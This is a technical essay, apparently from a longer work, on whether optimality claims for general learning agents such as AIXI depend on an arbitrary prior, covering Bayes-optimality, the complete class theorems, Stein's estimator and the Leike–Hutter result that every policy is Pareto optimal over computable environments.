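# Can optimality claims about general agents avoid dependence on an arbitrary prior?

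## What an optimality claim about a learning agent says, and where the prior enters

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most work assumes a restricted type of environment, such as one in which the agent can always recover from a mistake. The general problem drops these restrictions, so the agent has to act well in an unknown environment about which its designers may assume very little. Since 2000, theorists have proposed several agents for this problem and called some of them optimal. It is not obvious what "optimal" can mean here, because no agent does best in every environment.

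*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a short example with two possible worlds. An agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and only its first choice matters. In the first world, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action 1 leads to a reward of 0 forever. The second world swaps these outcomes. The agent can't tell which world it is in before choosing. If it picks 0, it gets the maximum reward in the first world and nothing in the second. Picking 1 reverses this, and tossing a coin gets it half the maximum in each world on average. An agent built for either world would get the maximum there. So calling a single agent optimal for both worlds together requires some rule for weighing its performance in one against its performance in the other.

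Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately leaves that rule out of his statement of the general problem, then considers eight candidate meanings of "optimal". Two fail immediately. One requires the agent to get the maximum reward at every step, which is impossible if the environment never gives it. The other requires the agent to follow the best policy for the true environment from the start, which it can't do without knowing which environment that is.

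### Environments, policies and value

At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action, and in this theory the policy is the agent. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken.

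Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates this with a game in which the player repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the three guesses are right with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the probabilities are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81, and the best policy is to guess 2 every time. The environment class, which is the set of environments over which one judges an agent, here has two members, fair coins and biased coins.

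To score a policy in an environment one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and an endless sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting: a reward i steps ahead counts γ^i times its face value, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps ahead as about 0.004. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

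V = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The choice of discount rate can change which agent looks better. *Universal Intelligence* compares an agent that quickly settles on a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has earned about 90 and the explorer about 36. After 1,000 steps, the explorer is ahead, 936 to 900. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the explorer never catches up, because its higher rewards start after step 80 and the first twenty or so steps carry most of the weight. The criteria below all take as given a discount function or some other way of totalling rewards.

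In the coin game with γ = 0.95, four simple policies have these values:

| Policy | Fair coins | Biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Always guess 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always guess 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| One-toss learner: guess 1 first, then 2 for ever if the first toss showed two heads, otherwise 1 for ever | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Statisticians call the environment the state of nature and the policy the decision rule, and they count losses instead of rewards. The risk of a decision rule is its expected loss in a given state of nature. With rewards scaled as above, the risk of a policy is 1 minus its value, so always guessing 1 has a risk of 0.50 with fair coins and 0.82 with biased ones. But a learning agent's actions partly determine which data it sees, whereas in the textbook statistical problem the data arrive before the decision.

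### Five criteria

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Always guessing 1 dominates always guessing 0. A policy that no other policy dominates is admissible, or "Pareto optimal" in papers on reinforcement learning.

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest value on average when a given prior weights the environments. A prior is a set of non-negative weights on the environments of the class, fixed before any observation. Among the four policies in the table, always guessing 1 has the best average if fair coins carry more than about 89 per cent of the weight. Below about 43 per cent, always guessing 2 is best, and in between it is the one-toss learner. (The Bayes-optimal policy among all possible ones would go on revising its opinion of the coins after every toss.)

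A minimax policy has the best worst case over the class. Of the four, that is the one-toss learner, whose worst value is 0.44.

Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the true environment. Measured in value, the one-toss learner's regret is 0.06 with fair coins and 0.15 with biased ones. A regret guarantee for a learning agent usually means that its shortfall in total undiscounted reward grows more slowly than linearly with time.

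Finally, a policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its value approaches over time the best value still attainable from the agent's current position. The one-toss learner fails this test because fair coins show two heads on the first toss a quarter of the time, and it then guesses 2 forever. An agent that keeps a running count of heads and guesses accordingly will end up guessing right in both environments.

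Only the second of these definitions mentions a prior, but the others may still depend on one. For example, under mild conditions, the complete class theorems of statistics link undominated rules to Bayes-optimal ones, which depend on a prior.

### The universal prior and AIXI

With two environments, one can try out all the weightings, but a general agent faces a much larger class. This is usually the class of all computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. *Universal Intelligence* gives two reasons for this restriction. Without it, some environments would have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them, and most would have hardly any structure to learn. The restricted class still contains infinitely many environments, with no upper limit on their complexity. Leike considers it a weak assumption that the true environment is in this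 class.

Having infinitely many environments does rule out weighting them equally, though, because equal positive weights add up to infinity and weights of zero add up to zero. As Legg and Hutter put it in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), some environments must count for more than others. This is where a prior enters, because someone has to choose the weights.

The standard answer goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a prior for predicting sequences of symbols. His prior uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that the machine's output begins with that sequence when its input is random bits, as if from a fair coin. A program ℓ bits long turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves a program's contribution, and a sequence with a short program gets a high probability.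 More generally, a universal prior is any prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment, usually more to those with shorter programs. The machine that runs the programs is called the reference machine.

This works well for prediction. Suppose a program of ℓ bits generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and a predictor always guesses whichever next symbol the universal prior makes more probable. Each time the guess is wrong, the prior had given the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can never drop below 2^(−ℓ), because the program that generates the sequence contributes that much on its own. The predictor therefore makes at most ℓ errors over the infinite sequence, and it does not need to know the program.

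Program length depends on the reference machine, which is an arbitrary choice, but the invariance theorem limits the effect of that choice. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other, given a translator of some fixed length c. So a sequence whose shortest program has ℓ bits on the first machine has a program of at most ℓ + c bits on the second, whatever the sequence is. Changing the reference machine therefore changes program lengths, and the bound on prediction errors, by at most a constant.

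How useful this bound is depends on the size of the constant, which has no general limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that on a machine whose shortest program is longer than m bits, the bound does not guarantee fewer than m errors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also concedes that the error bounds, though finite, can be arbitrarily large on any particular sequence. For every choice of machine, however, the errors on a computable sequence eventually stop.

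AIXI is Hutter's extension of this scheme from prediction to action. At each step it takes all the environment programs that would have produced its percepts so far, weights each by 2^(−ℓ), and chooses the action that begins the plan with the highest weighted average of future reward. No computer can carry this out exactly, so AIXI is an ideal rather than a design. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy for the mixture, which is the environment formed by adding up all the environments in the class, each multiplied by its prior weight. A policy's value in the mixture equals its average value under the prior, so AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction. The theory remains a reference point in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that places "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence and calls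 it theoretically well understood.

Hutter described AIXI as "parameter-free" and as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, while noting that it "(slightly) depends" on the universal Turing machine. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead uses "nearly parameter-free". The invariance theorem makes "slightly" defensible for prediction in the long run, but it is much less clear that the word also applies to action.

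The two examples above show why. In the coin game, the player sees how the coins fall whatever the guess was. Suppose the coins are biased and the prior gives fair coins 99 per cent of the weight. Each toss that shows two heads multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 0.81/0.25, or 3.24, and four such tosses in a row make bias the likelier hypothesis, so the bad prior misleads the player for only a few rounds. In Hutter's two worlds, a prior that puts 51 per cent on the wrong world leads the agent to take the wrong first action. The agent then learns which world it is in, but too late to use the knowledge. This is a trap, a situation with poor prospects that no later action can undo. Even without traps, an agent gets no evidence about what would have followed from actions it never tries, so a mistaken belief about those actions can last indefinitely. Leike and Hutter found universal priors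 under which AIXI misbehaves drastically, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging on optimal action.

### Two tests for a criterion

For any optimality criterion for general agents, we therefore have to ask whether it excludes any policy and whether which policies count as optimal depends on a prior that someone had to choose.

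A criterion fails the first test, and is vacuous, if every policy meets it or none can. "Best in every environment" is vacuous because no policy can meet it, as Hutter's two worlds show. A criterion fails the second test, and is prior-relative, if its result changes with the prior. Bayes-optimality is openly prior-relative. In the coin game, the ranking of three policies changed twice as the weight on fair coins rose. A prior-relative criterion can still be useful, since a designer with good reasons for a particular prior may want exactly the agent that is best under it. But the optimality claim is then about the agent and the prior together, and someone with a different prior has no reason to accept it.

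A criterion can pass both tests and still give results that depend on an arbitrary choice of environment class. In the coin game, always guessing 0 is a dominated policy. It is no longer dominated if we add a third environment to the class, in which each coin lands tails nine times in ten. Always guessing 0 is the best policy for those coins, and since any history of tosses can occur with them, a policy that ever guessed anything else would do worse there. If we instead remove the biased coins from the original class and keep only the fair ones, always guessing 1 becomes best on average, best in the worst case and free of regret, exactly as if a prior had put all its weight on fair coins.

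## Undominated decision rules and the complete class theorems

Admissibility is the weakest of the five criteria and the hardest to object to, because nobody has a reason to use a dominated rule when the rule that dominates it is available, whatever their prior. But admissibility is still connected to priors. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, found that under suitable conditions every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The Bayes-optimal rules then form a complete class, so a statistician can ignore all other rules without losing anything.

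The conditions are mildest when the numbers of states, observations and actions are all finite, the case Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) studied in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* have an example small enough to check by hand. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and a statistician who sees only its colour has to name the urn. The loss is 10 for a wrong answer when the ball came from urn 1, 6 for a wrong answer when it came from urn 2, and 0 for a correct answer. A deterministic rule assigns an urn to each colour, so there are eight such rules.

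| Answer "urn 1" if the ball is | Risk if it is urn 1 | Risk if it is urn 2 | Best on average when urn 1 has a weight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never) | 10 | 0 | under 15% |
| green | 3 | 1.2 | 15% to 55% |
| blue | 8 | 2.4 | dominated |
| red | 9 | 2.4 | dominated |
| red or blue | 7 | 4.8 | dominated |
| red or green | 2 | 3.6 | dominated |
| blue or green | 1 | 3.6 | 55% to 71% |
| any colour | 0 | 6 | over 71% |

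Four of the eight rules are dominated, so we can eliminate them without using a prior. "Green only" dominates three of them, and "blue or green" dominates the fourth, "red or green". Each of the four remaining rules is best on average for some range of priors, as the theorem requires.

The same reasoning applies to learning agents. If there are finitely many environments, percepts, actions and time steps, there are also finitely many deterministic policies. The agent influences its own data, which makes each value harder to compute but does not change the rest of the argument.

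### Why randomised rules matter

The urn example works without coin tosses, but the theorem in general needs them. *Complete Class*, an online essay on the foundations of decision theory, describes a choice among three actions whose payoffs in two possible worlds are (2,2), (1,10) and (10,1). Neither of the other actions dominates (2,2), because (1,10) is worse in the first world and (10,1) is worse in the second. Yet no prior gives (2,2) the best average. If the first world has probability p, the other two actions average 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p. These sum to 11, so at least one is 5.5 or more. With only these three options, (2,2) would therefore be an admissible choice that fits no prior.

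Tossing a fair coin between (1,10) and (10,1) changes this. The coin-tosser expects 5.5 in each world, and (5.5,5.5) dominates (2,2). In general, a randomised rule picks one of the deterministic rules with fixed probabilities, and its risk in each state is the corresponding average of their risks. (A rule that randomises afresh after each observation comes to the same thing, as the lecture notes prove.)

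A Bayesian never needs to randomise. Under any prior, a mixture's average payoff lies between the averages of the rules it mixes, so it can't beat the best of them. With equal weights on the two worlds, for instance, (1,10), (10,1) and the coin toss all average 5.5. Mixtures matter here because they can dominate rules that no deterministic rule dominates. An agent that can only follow deterministic policies could therefore settle on (2,2) without passing up anything better in both worlds.

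*Complete Class* raises another problem with mixtures. An argument that agents ought to use probabilities should not assume probabilities, and so far this one does so twice, in the chances of each observation and in the coin tosses. The first assumption is easy to remove by counting each combination of a true state and a measurement error as a separate world, so that every observation has probability 0 or 1. The essay concedes that the coins are "much more central to the argument" and only sketches a repair, in which the results of the coin tosses also become part of the world.

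### The proof

The lecture notes prove that admissible rules are Bayes-optimal in three words: "See the picture!" The picture is the following.

A rule's risks in the l possible states form a vector of l numbers. "Green only", for example, is the point (3, 1.2) in a plane. Let S be the set of risk vectors of all rules, including randomised ones. Mixing two rules in the proportions λ and 1 − λ mixes their risk vectors in the same proportions, so S is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

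Suppose an admissible rule has risk vector r. Let Q be the set of vectors that are no higher than r in any coordinate and lower in at least one. Q is convex too, since averaging two such vectors gives another. S and Q have no point in common, because a rule with a risk vector in Q would dominate the original rule, contradicting its admissibility.

The separating hyperplane theorem is a standard result about convex sets. If two of them do not overlap, one can fit a flat surface between them (a line, if there are two states). In symbols, there are numbers p₁, …, p_l, not all zero, such that

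p₁q₁ + … + p_l q_l ≤ p₁s₁ + … + p_l s_l for every q in Q and every s in S.

None of the numbers pᵢ can be negative, because Q extends without limit towards lower risk in every coordinate, and a negative pᵢ would make the left-hand side grow without bound. Dividing the numbers by their sum makes them add up to 1, so they form a prior. Q contains points arbitrarily close to r, so the inequality also holds with r in place of q. The left-hand side is then the average risk of the admissible rule under the prior p, and the right-hand side is the average risk of an arbitrary rule under p. The admissible rule is therefore Bayes-optimal for p.

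Geometrically, the prior is the normal (the perpendicular direction) to the separating surface. In the two-world example, the undominated payoffs lie on the line segment from (1,10) to (10,1). For a payoff that mixes both actions, only the line through these two points separates the sets, and its normal gives each world a weight of one half. At the end point (1,10), other lines also separate the sets, so the prior can be any that puts at most half its weight on the first world.

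### Priors that give a state no weight

Conversely, a rule is admissible if it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state positive weight. A rule that dominated it would have a lower risk in some state and a higher risk in none, so its average risk under that prior would be lower, which contradicts Bayes-optimality.

The argument fails if the prior gives some state zero weight. Suppose the two-world example also has an action that pays (10,0), and the prior puts all its weight on the first world. The actions (10,1) and (10,0) both average 10 and nothing else does better, so both are Bayes-optimal. But (10,1) dominates (10,0), since it pays the same in the first world and more in the second, which has zero weight. This problem arises only when there is a tie, so a rule that is the only Bayes-optimal one for its prior is always admissible.

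Popular statements tend to blur this distinction. *Complete Class*, for example, states that a rule is admissible "if and only if it is Bayes-optimal with respect to ...", but (10,0) is a counterexample to the "if". Just before this, the essay correctly proves that a rule is admissible if it is Bayes-optimal for a prior with positive weight on every state, which it calls non-dogmatic. In a finite problem, every admissible rule is also Bayes-optimal for some non-dogmatic prior. This is a textbook theorem, and *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) relies on it. So in finite problems, the admissible rules are exactly those that are Bayes-optimal for some non-dogmatic prior.

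Another remedy is to break ties in stages. If (10,1) and (10,0) tie under a prior on the first world, a second prior on the other world breaks the tie in favor of (10,1). In *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems With Finite Sample Spaces*, Brown builds a complete class with a stepwise procedure of this general kind, constructing Bayes rules for a modified problem at each step.

### Infinitely many states

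The theorem is difficult to apply to general agents because the usual environment classes are infinite. Wald's 1947 theorems allowed infinitely many states, but only if the set of states was compact (roughly, bounded and including its boundary) and losses and risks varied smoothly in a strong sense. Duanmu and Roy (2016) point out in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that one of the most familiar problems in statistics fails these conditions.

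Suppose we want to estimate the unknown mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1, under squared-error loss. The obvious estimate is the sample mean, which for a single observation x is x itself. Its risk is then 1 whatever θ is. A Bayesian whose prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ instead estimates θ as τ²/(τ² + 1) times x. This moves the estimate slightly towards zero and lowers the risk, averaged over the prior, to τ²/(τ² + 1), or about 0.99 for τ = 10. For every other prior, some estimator also has an average risk below 1, so the sample mean is not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

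The sample mean is still admissible. If some rival dominated it, the rival would be better by at least some fixed amount over an interval of θ, since risks vary continuously with θ here. Under a very wide normal prior, that interval has a probability roughly proportional to 1/τ, so the rival's average advantage over the sample mean shrinks no faster than 1/τ. The Bayes-optimal estimator's advantage over the sample mean is only 1/(τ² + 1), which shrinks faster. For a large enough τ, the rival would therefore beat the Bayes-optimal estimator on average, which is impossible.

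There are two classical ways to count such rules as Bayesian. One is to allow limits. As τ grows, τ²/(τ² + 1) approaches 1 and the Bayesian's estimate approaches x. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, introduced rules that are "Bayes in the wide sense", meaning that for any margin, however small, some prior brings the rule within that margin of the best average. The other is to allow improper priors, whose weights add up to infinity. Spreading weight evenly along the entire number line and applying Bayes' rule mechanically gives a proper normal distribution centred on x, so the estimate is x.

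The theorems that every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules, or Bayes-optimal for an improper prior, need their own regularity conditions, which are stricter for improper priors. Using priors that aren't ordinary probability distributions also allows paradoxes. For example, the overall probability of an event can fall outside the range of its probabilities in each of an exhaustive list of cases. And a limit of Bayes rules need not be admissible, as Charles Stein showed in 1956 with the sample mean.

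### Stein's example

Suppose there are ten unknown means instead of one. They can belong to unrelated quantities, such as a wheat harvest, the weight of a chocolate bar and the attendance at a tennis tournament. Someone measures each once, with a normal error of variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the ten squared estimation errors. Using each measurement as the estimate of its mean has a risk of 10, whatever the true means are.

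The James–Stein estimator multiplies all the measurements by a common factor, which for k means is

1 − (k − 2)/|x|²,

where |x|² is the sum of the squared measurements. Its risk works out as k − (k − 2)² · E[1/|x|²]. The expectation in this formula is always positive, so for three or more means the risk is below k everywhere, and the sample mean is inadmissible. The gain is largest when all the means are zero. The average of 1/|x|² is then 1/(k − 2), and the risk is 2, however many means there are. With ten means that is 10 − 64/8 = 2, against 10 for the sample mean. Away from zero the advantage fades. If all ten means are equal to 1, the risk is about 6.2, and if they are all equal to 5, it is about 9.75.

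The admissibility proof for a single mean gives a clue to why the trouble starts at three. The rival's advantage has to come from some region of possible means, and in k dimensions a wide normal prior gives a fixed region a probability proportional to 1/τᵏ. The sample mean's shortfall against the Bayes-optimal estimator still shrinks like 1/τ². From three dimensions on, the region's probability falls faster than the shortfall, so the contradiction never arrives. (In two dimensions the rates are equal and the proof needs a more careful choice of priors, but the sample mean is still admissible.)

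So admissibility can exclude a rule that everyone considered reasonable. Maximum likelihood and least squares both give the sample mean in this problem, and statisticians had used it for well over a century. Stein's result depends on measuring loss as the total over all ten quantities. Shrinking may well make the estimate of the wheat harvest worse, so the result gives someone who cares only about wheat no reason to shrink.

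It is much less clear what should replace the sample mean. Shrinking the measurements towards any ten numbers fixed in advance, not just towards zero, gives an estimator that dominates the sample mean and has a risk of 2 if those numbers are the true means. The James–Stein estimator is also inadmissible. For ten means, its shrinkage factor is negative when |x|² is below 8, which flips the sign of every estimate, and replacing a negative factor with zero improves the estimator. The statistician thus has a reason to give up the sample mean that does not depend on a prior, but the only sensible guide to where to shrink is a view about where the means are likely to be. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* derives versions of the estimator from a normal prior centred on zero, with the variance of the prior estimated from the data.

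### Priors with infinitesimal weights

Limits and improper priors restore the link between admissible and Bayes-optimal rules only under certain conditions. Duanmu and Roy remove these conditions by changing the number system. Their result concerns extended admissible rules, a somewhat larger class than the admissible ones. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule beats it by at least some fixed margin in every state. The sample mean for ten quantities is extended admissible even though the James–Stein estimator dominates it. James–Stein's advantage shrinks toward zero as the true means grow, and no other estimator keeps its risk a fixed amount below the sample mean's risk of 10 in every state.

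The priors in their theorem have weights from the hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers, infinitesimals (positive but smaller than every positive real number), and infinite numbers. A rule with finite risks is extended admissible if and only if, for some such prior, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest attainable. The ten-quantity sample mean meets this condition under a normal prior with an infinite standard deviation K, because its average risk exceeds the minimum by 10/(K² + 1), which is infinitesimal. The theorem needs neither compactness nor continuity. The proof is essentially the one for finite problems, because the hyperreal setting contains sets that include every ordinary state and yet obey the rules for finite sets, so one can again fit a hyperplane between two convex sets.

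One of their examples amounts to estimating a coin's probability of heads from one toss, again with squared error, when that probability can be any number above 0 and up to 1. Always answering 0 is admissible, because any other rule does worse when the probability is close enough to 0. But a Bayesian with an ordinary prior never answers 0, because the estimate is an average of possible values that are all above 0. If the prior is instead concentrated on an infinitesimal probability of heads, the average loss from answering 0 is also infinitesimal, so the rule is within an infinitesimal of optimal. When the set of states is compact and risks are continuous, infinitesimals are unnecessary, and the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes-optimal ones in the ordinary sense.

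Duanmu and colleagues later proved the matching result for admissibility itself. If the available rules include all mixtures, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal, among the ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal. A problem with two states and infinitely many actions shows why the infinitesimals are needed. Suppose the actions are the points of a disc of radius 1 centred on (1,1), where a point's coordinates are its losses in the two states. The point (1,0) is admissible because it is the only action with no loss in the second state. But the disc's tangent at that point is horizontal, which corresponds to zero weight on the first state. If the first state has any ordinary positive weight, a point slightly further round the rim has a lower average loss. If the weight is infinitesimal, no ordinary point has a lower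 average loss, because the weight is too small to outweigh any ordinary difference in the second state. It still breaks ties between actions with the same loss in the second state, so no dominated action can be Bayes-optimal.

An older alternative for bounded losses is a theorem of Heath and Sudderth (1978), quoted by Duanmu and Roy. It states that the extended admissible rules in a convex class are exactly the Bayes-optimal ones for finitely additive priors. Such a prior can give each whole number a weight of zero and all of them together a weight of one. Rewards between 0 and 1, discounted as before, are bounded, so a theorem of this sort is available for general agents. But the resulting prior may be very strange, and hardly one a designer would have written down to describe what to expect.

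### What the theorem leaves open

Admissibility is a weak requirement, even in the urn problem. Always answering "urn 1" and never answering it are both admissible rules, though both ignore the ball. Each is best on average for someone who is sure enough of the answer beforehand. Preferring "green only" to either rule requires a prior or some other criterion, and the complete class theorem supplies neither. *Complete Class* acknowledges that the argument is only for "some" prior, and that the case for Bayesian reasoning is weaker when the sets involved are infinite.

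The behaviour also doesn't determine a single prior. "Green only" is best for any prior probability of urn 1 between 15 and 55 per cent, so two statisticians with different opinions can follow the same rule. This range also depends on the losses. If both mistakes carry a loss of 1, instead of 10 and 6, the same rules dominate each other, but the range for "green only" becomes 22 to 67 per cent. Someone who sees only the answers therefore can't tell whether a statistician favours urn 1 because she thinks it is likely or because she thinks missing it would be worse.

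The weights need not be beliefs. *Complete Class* observes that the proof does not require the states to be possible worlds about which an agent is uncertain. If people replace worlds, the same hyperplane gives each person a weight, and any collective choice that no alternative dominates maximises the weighted sum of everyone's utilities. This result is close to John Harsanyi's theorem about utilitarianism, and its weights measure each person's influence on the decision, not probability.

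An agent's decisions can also fit a prior without the agent using one, which matters when people cite the theorem to argue about capable agents. For example, the rule "green: urn 1, otherwise: urn 2" is Bayes-optimal, but someone can follow it without having a prior or calculating any averages. The prior is found only by working out the risks of all the rules and drawing a line that separates two convex sets.

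## Why every policy is undominated when all computable environments count

The complete class theorem links the undominated rules to the Bayes-optimal ones, which is informative only if some rules are dominated, as four of the eight were in the urn problem. But over all computable environments, no policy dominates any other.

### AIXI is undominated, and so is everything else

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. The proof is the one given above for non-dogmatic priors, and it applies because AIXI's prior gives every environment positive weight. The argument works for any environment class. Hutter called Pareto optimality a "necessary condition" for an agent that aims to be optimal, and in small classes it excludes some agents, such as the player in the coin game who always guesses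 0.

Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. AIXI is Pareto optimal, as Hutter claimed, but so is an agent that ignores its observations and repeats one action forever.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose policy B dominates policy A. Then B does better than A somewhere, so the two must at some point act differently. Take the first history that both could produce and after which they choose different actions. Say this happens at step 5, where A goes left and B goes right. Now consider an environment that works as follows:

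1. In steps 1 to 4 it returns the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does.
2. If the agent goes left at step 5, it pays a reward of 1 at that step and at every later one.
3. If the agent does anything else at step 5, it pays 0 at that step and at every later one.

A and B see the same things for four steps, so they act alike and earn the same rewards. From step 5 on, A earns 1 per step and B earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference in value is

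(1 − 0.9) · (0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + …) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

So A does better than B in this environment. The environment is computable, even if A and B are not, because its program only has to store four percepts and one action. It therefore belongs to the class, so B does not dominate A. Leike and Hutter call environments of this kind "buddy environments", since each rewards one policy and punishes its rival.

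If we swap the rewards for left and right, we get an environment in which B beats A by the same amount. So whenever two policies act differently after a history that both can produce, each beats the other in some environment. If A and B first differ at step 50, the gap is only 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, but that is enough to prevent domination. B could be far better than A in every environment anyone has encountered and still not dominate it. Hutter saw that one might accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many, but weighing the two requires a prior.

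### How little the proof needs

The 2015 theorem covers deterministic policies. Leike extended it in 2016 to policies that randomise. If A goes left at the crucial point with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, the environment that pays for going left still favours A, though only by a tenth of the earlier gap if both are certain to reach that point. (If they have already randomised on the way there, the environment should pay only when the agent's earlier actions match the history too. Otherwise other routes to step 5 could cancel the difference.)

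Removing the extremely complicated environments from the class would not make the criterion exclude any policy, because the buddy environments are simple. The one above needs only seven states, five to count the steps and one for each outcome. Leike and Hutter point out that it is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the environment has a limited memory that the agent can't fully see. Every policy is therefore still undominated when the class is restricted to environments of that type.

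The argument also works without traps. The environment could give a reward of 1 for going left at step 5 and 0 at every later step whatever the agent does, so that no choice has lasting consequences. A's advantage would shrink to 0.066, but B would still fail to dominate A. The proof does need a class in which any history can precede a reward for any action. In such a class, nothing the agent has seen can rule out that the next reward is for an absurd action.

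### A sign that may be wrong

A smaller example shows what makes it possible to exclude policies. A reward lies on the left or the right, and a sign points to one side. The agent sees the sign and picks a side once. It can follow the sign, go the opposite way, always go left, or always go right.

| Sign points | Reward is on the | Follow | Invert | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
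| left | left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| left | right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right | left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose first that the sign is always right, so that the class contains only the worlds in the top two rows. Following the sign then earns the reward in both worlds, and every other policy misses it in at least one. Only "follow" is admissible, whatever probability we assign to the reward being on the left.

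If we add the two worlds in which the sign is wrong, each deterministic policy gets the reward in exactly two of the four worlds, so none dominates another. Randomised policies don't dominate either. An agent that goes left with probability 0.7 when the sign points left has a value of 0.7 in one world and 0.3 in another, and its values in the two worlds where the sign points right also add up to 1. Every policy's four values therefore add up to 2, but a policy that dominated another would need a higher total.

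The agent, actions and rewards are the same in both versions. "Invert" was inadmissible only because we had assumed a link between the sign and the reward, and it becomes admissible once we drop that assumption. When we allow all computable environments, we drop every assumption of this kind.

Stein's example works because it makes such an assumption. The James–Stein estimator dominates the sample mean, whatever the true means are, if each measurement has a normal error of variance 1, which is a substantial assumption about how measurements relate to the quantities measured. Suppose we instead treat every combination of true means and measurements as a possible world. In one of these worlds, all ten true means are 3 and all ten measurements are exactly right. The sample mean has no loss there, but the James–Stein estimator shrinks each measurement from 3 to about 2.73, for a total loss of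 0.71, so it no longer dominates.

Few statisticians would accept this defence of the sample mean, because they can often check an instrument's error distribution by measuring known quantities. Two people who disagree completely about the ten means can still agree about that distribution, and Stein's argument then applies to both. The designer of a general agent has no such shared assumption if the environment class contains every computable relation between what the agent sees and what earns it a reward.

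### How finely to describe the world

This also reveals a problem with one way of strengthening the complete class theorem. Suppose the sign is right nine times in ten. The usual statistical description has two worlds, one for each position of the reward, and the chance of a wrong sign is part of both. Following the sign then has a value of 0.9 in each world and inverting it a value of 0.1, so "follow" dominates "invert". ("Always left" and "always right" are both undominated, since each is certain to succeed in one of the worlds.)

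We can describe the same situation with the four deterministic worlds in the table, and then no policy dominates any other. The figure of nine in ten is now part of the prior, which gives the worlds with a correct sign nine times the total weight of the others. Inverting every sign was a mistake under any prior in the earlier description, but here it only reflects an unusual prior.

*Complete Class* takes this step to avoid assuming probabilities of observations. In its example, a thermometer shows one degree when the true temperature is zero. The essay treats this as one world, and the same temperature with a correct reading as another. The essay is right that this loses no expressive power, but the step also lets the prior relate readings to temperatures in any way, so many more rules become Bayes-optimal for some prior.

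In the urn problem, every rule is undominated if we treat each pairing of an urn with a colour as a separate world. There are then six worlds, and a rule's answer for a green ball doesn't affect its loss in the worlds with a red or blue one. Any two of the eight rules disagree about some colour, and each is right in one of the two worlds with that colour, so neither dominates the other. The four rules we eliminated earlier are therefore admissible again. For example, answering "urn 1" only for a red ball is best for someone who is sure that a red ball would come from urn 1 and any other ball from urn 2. The contents of the urns make that opinion unreasonable, but they no longer affect which rules dominate which.

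After this change, the theorem can still rule out some policies. If the agent facing the sign can also stay where it is, and staying never gives any reward, then always staying is dominated. This follows because the payoff of each action in each world is fixed in advance, as is usual in statistics. In general reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the percept and comes from the unknown environment, so some environment in the class rewards staying. For any computable policy, there is an environment that gives reward 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. The policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that puts all its weight on that environment. At this level of generality, we therefore learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it fits some prior.

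### The no-free-lunch theorems

The better-known "no-free-lunch" theorems sound very similar. David Wolpert and C. Schaffer proved these theorems about learning from examples in the 1990s, and Wolpert took them to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

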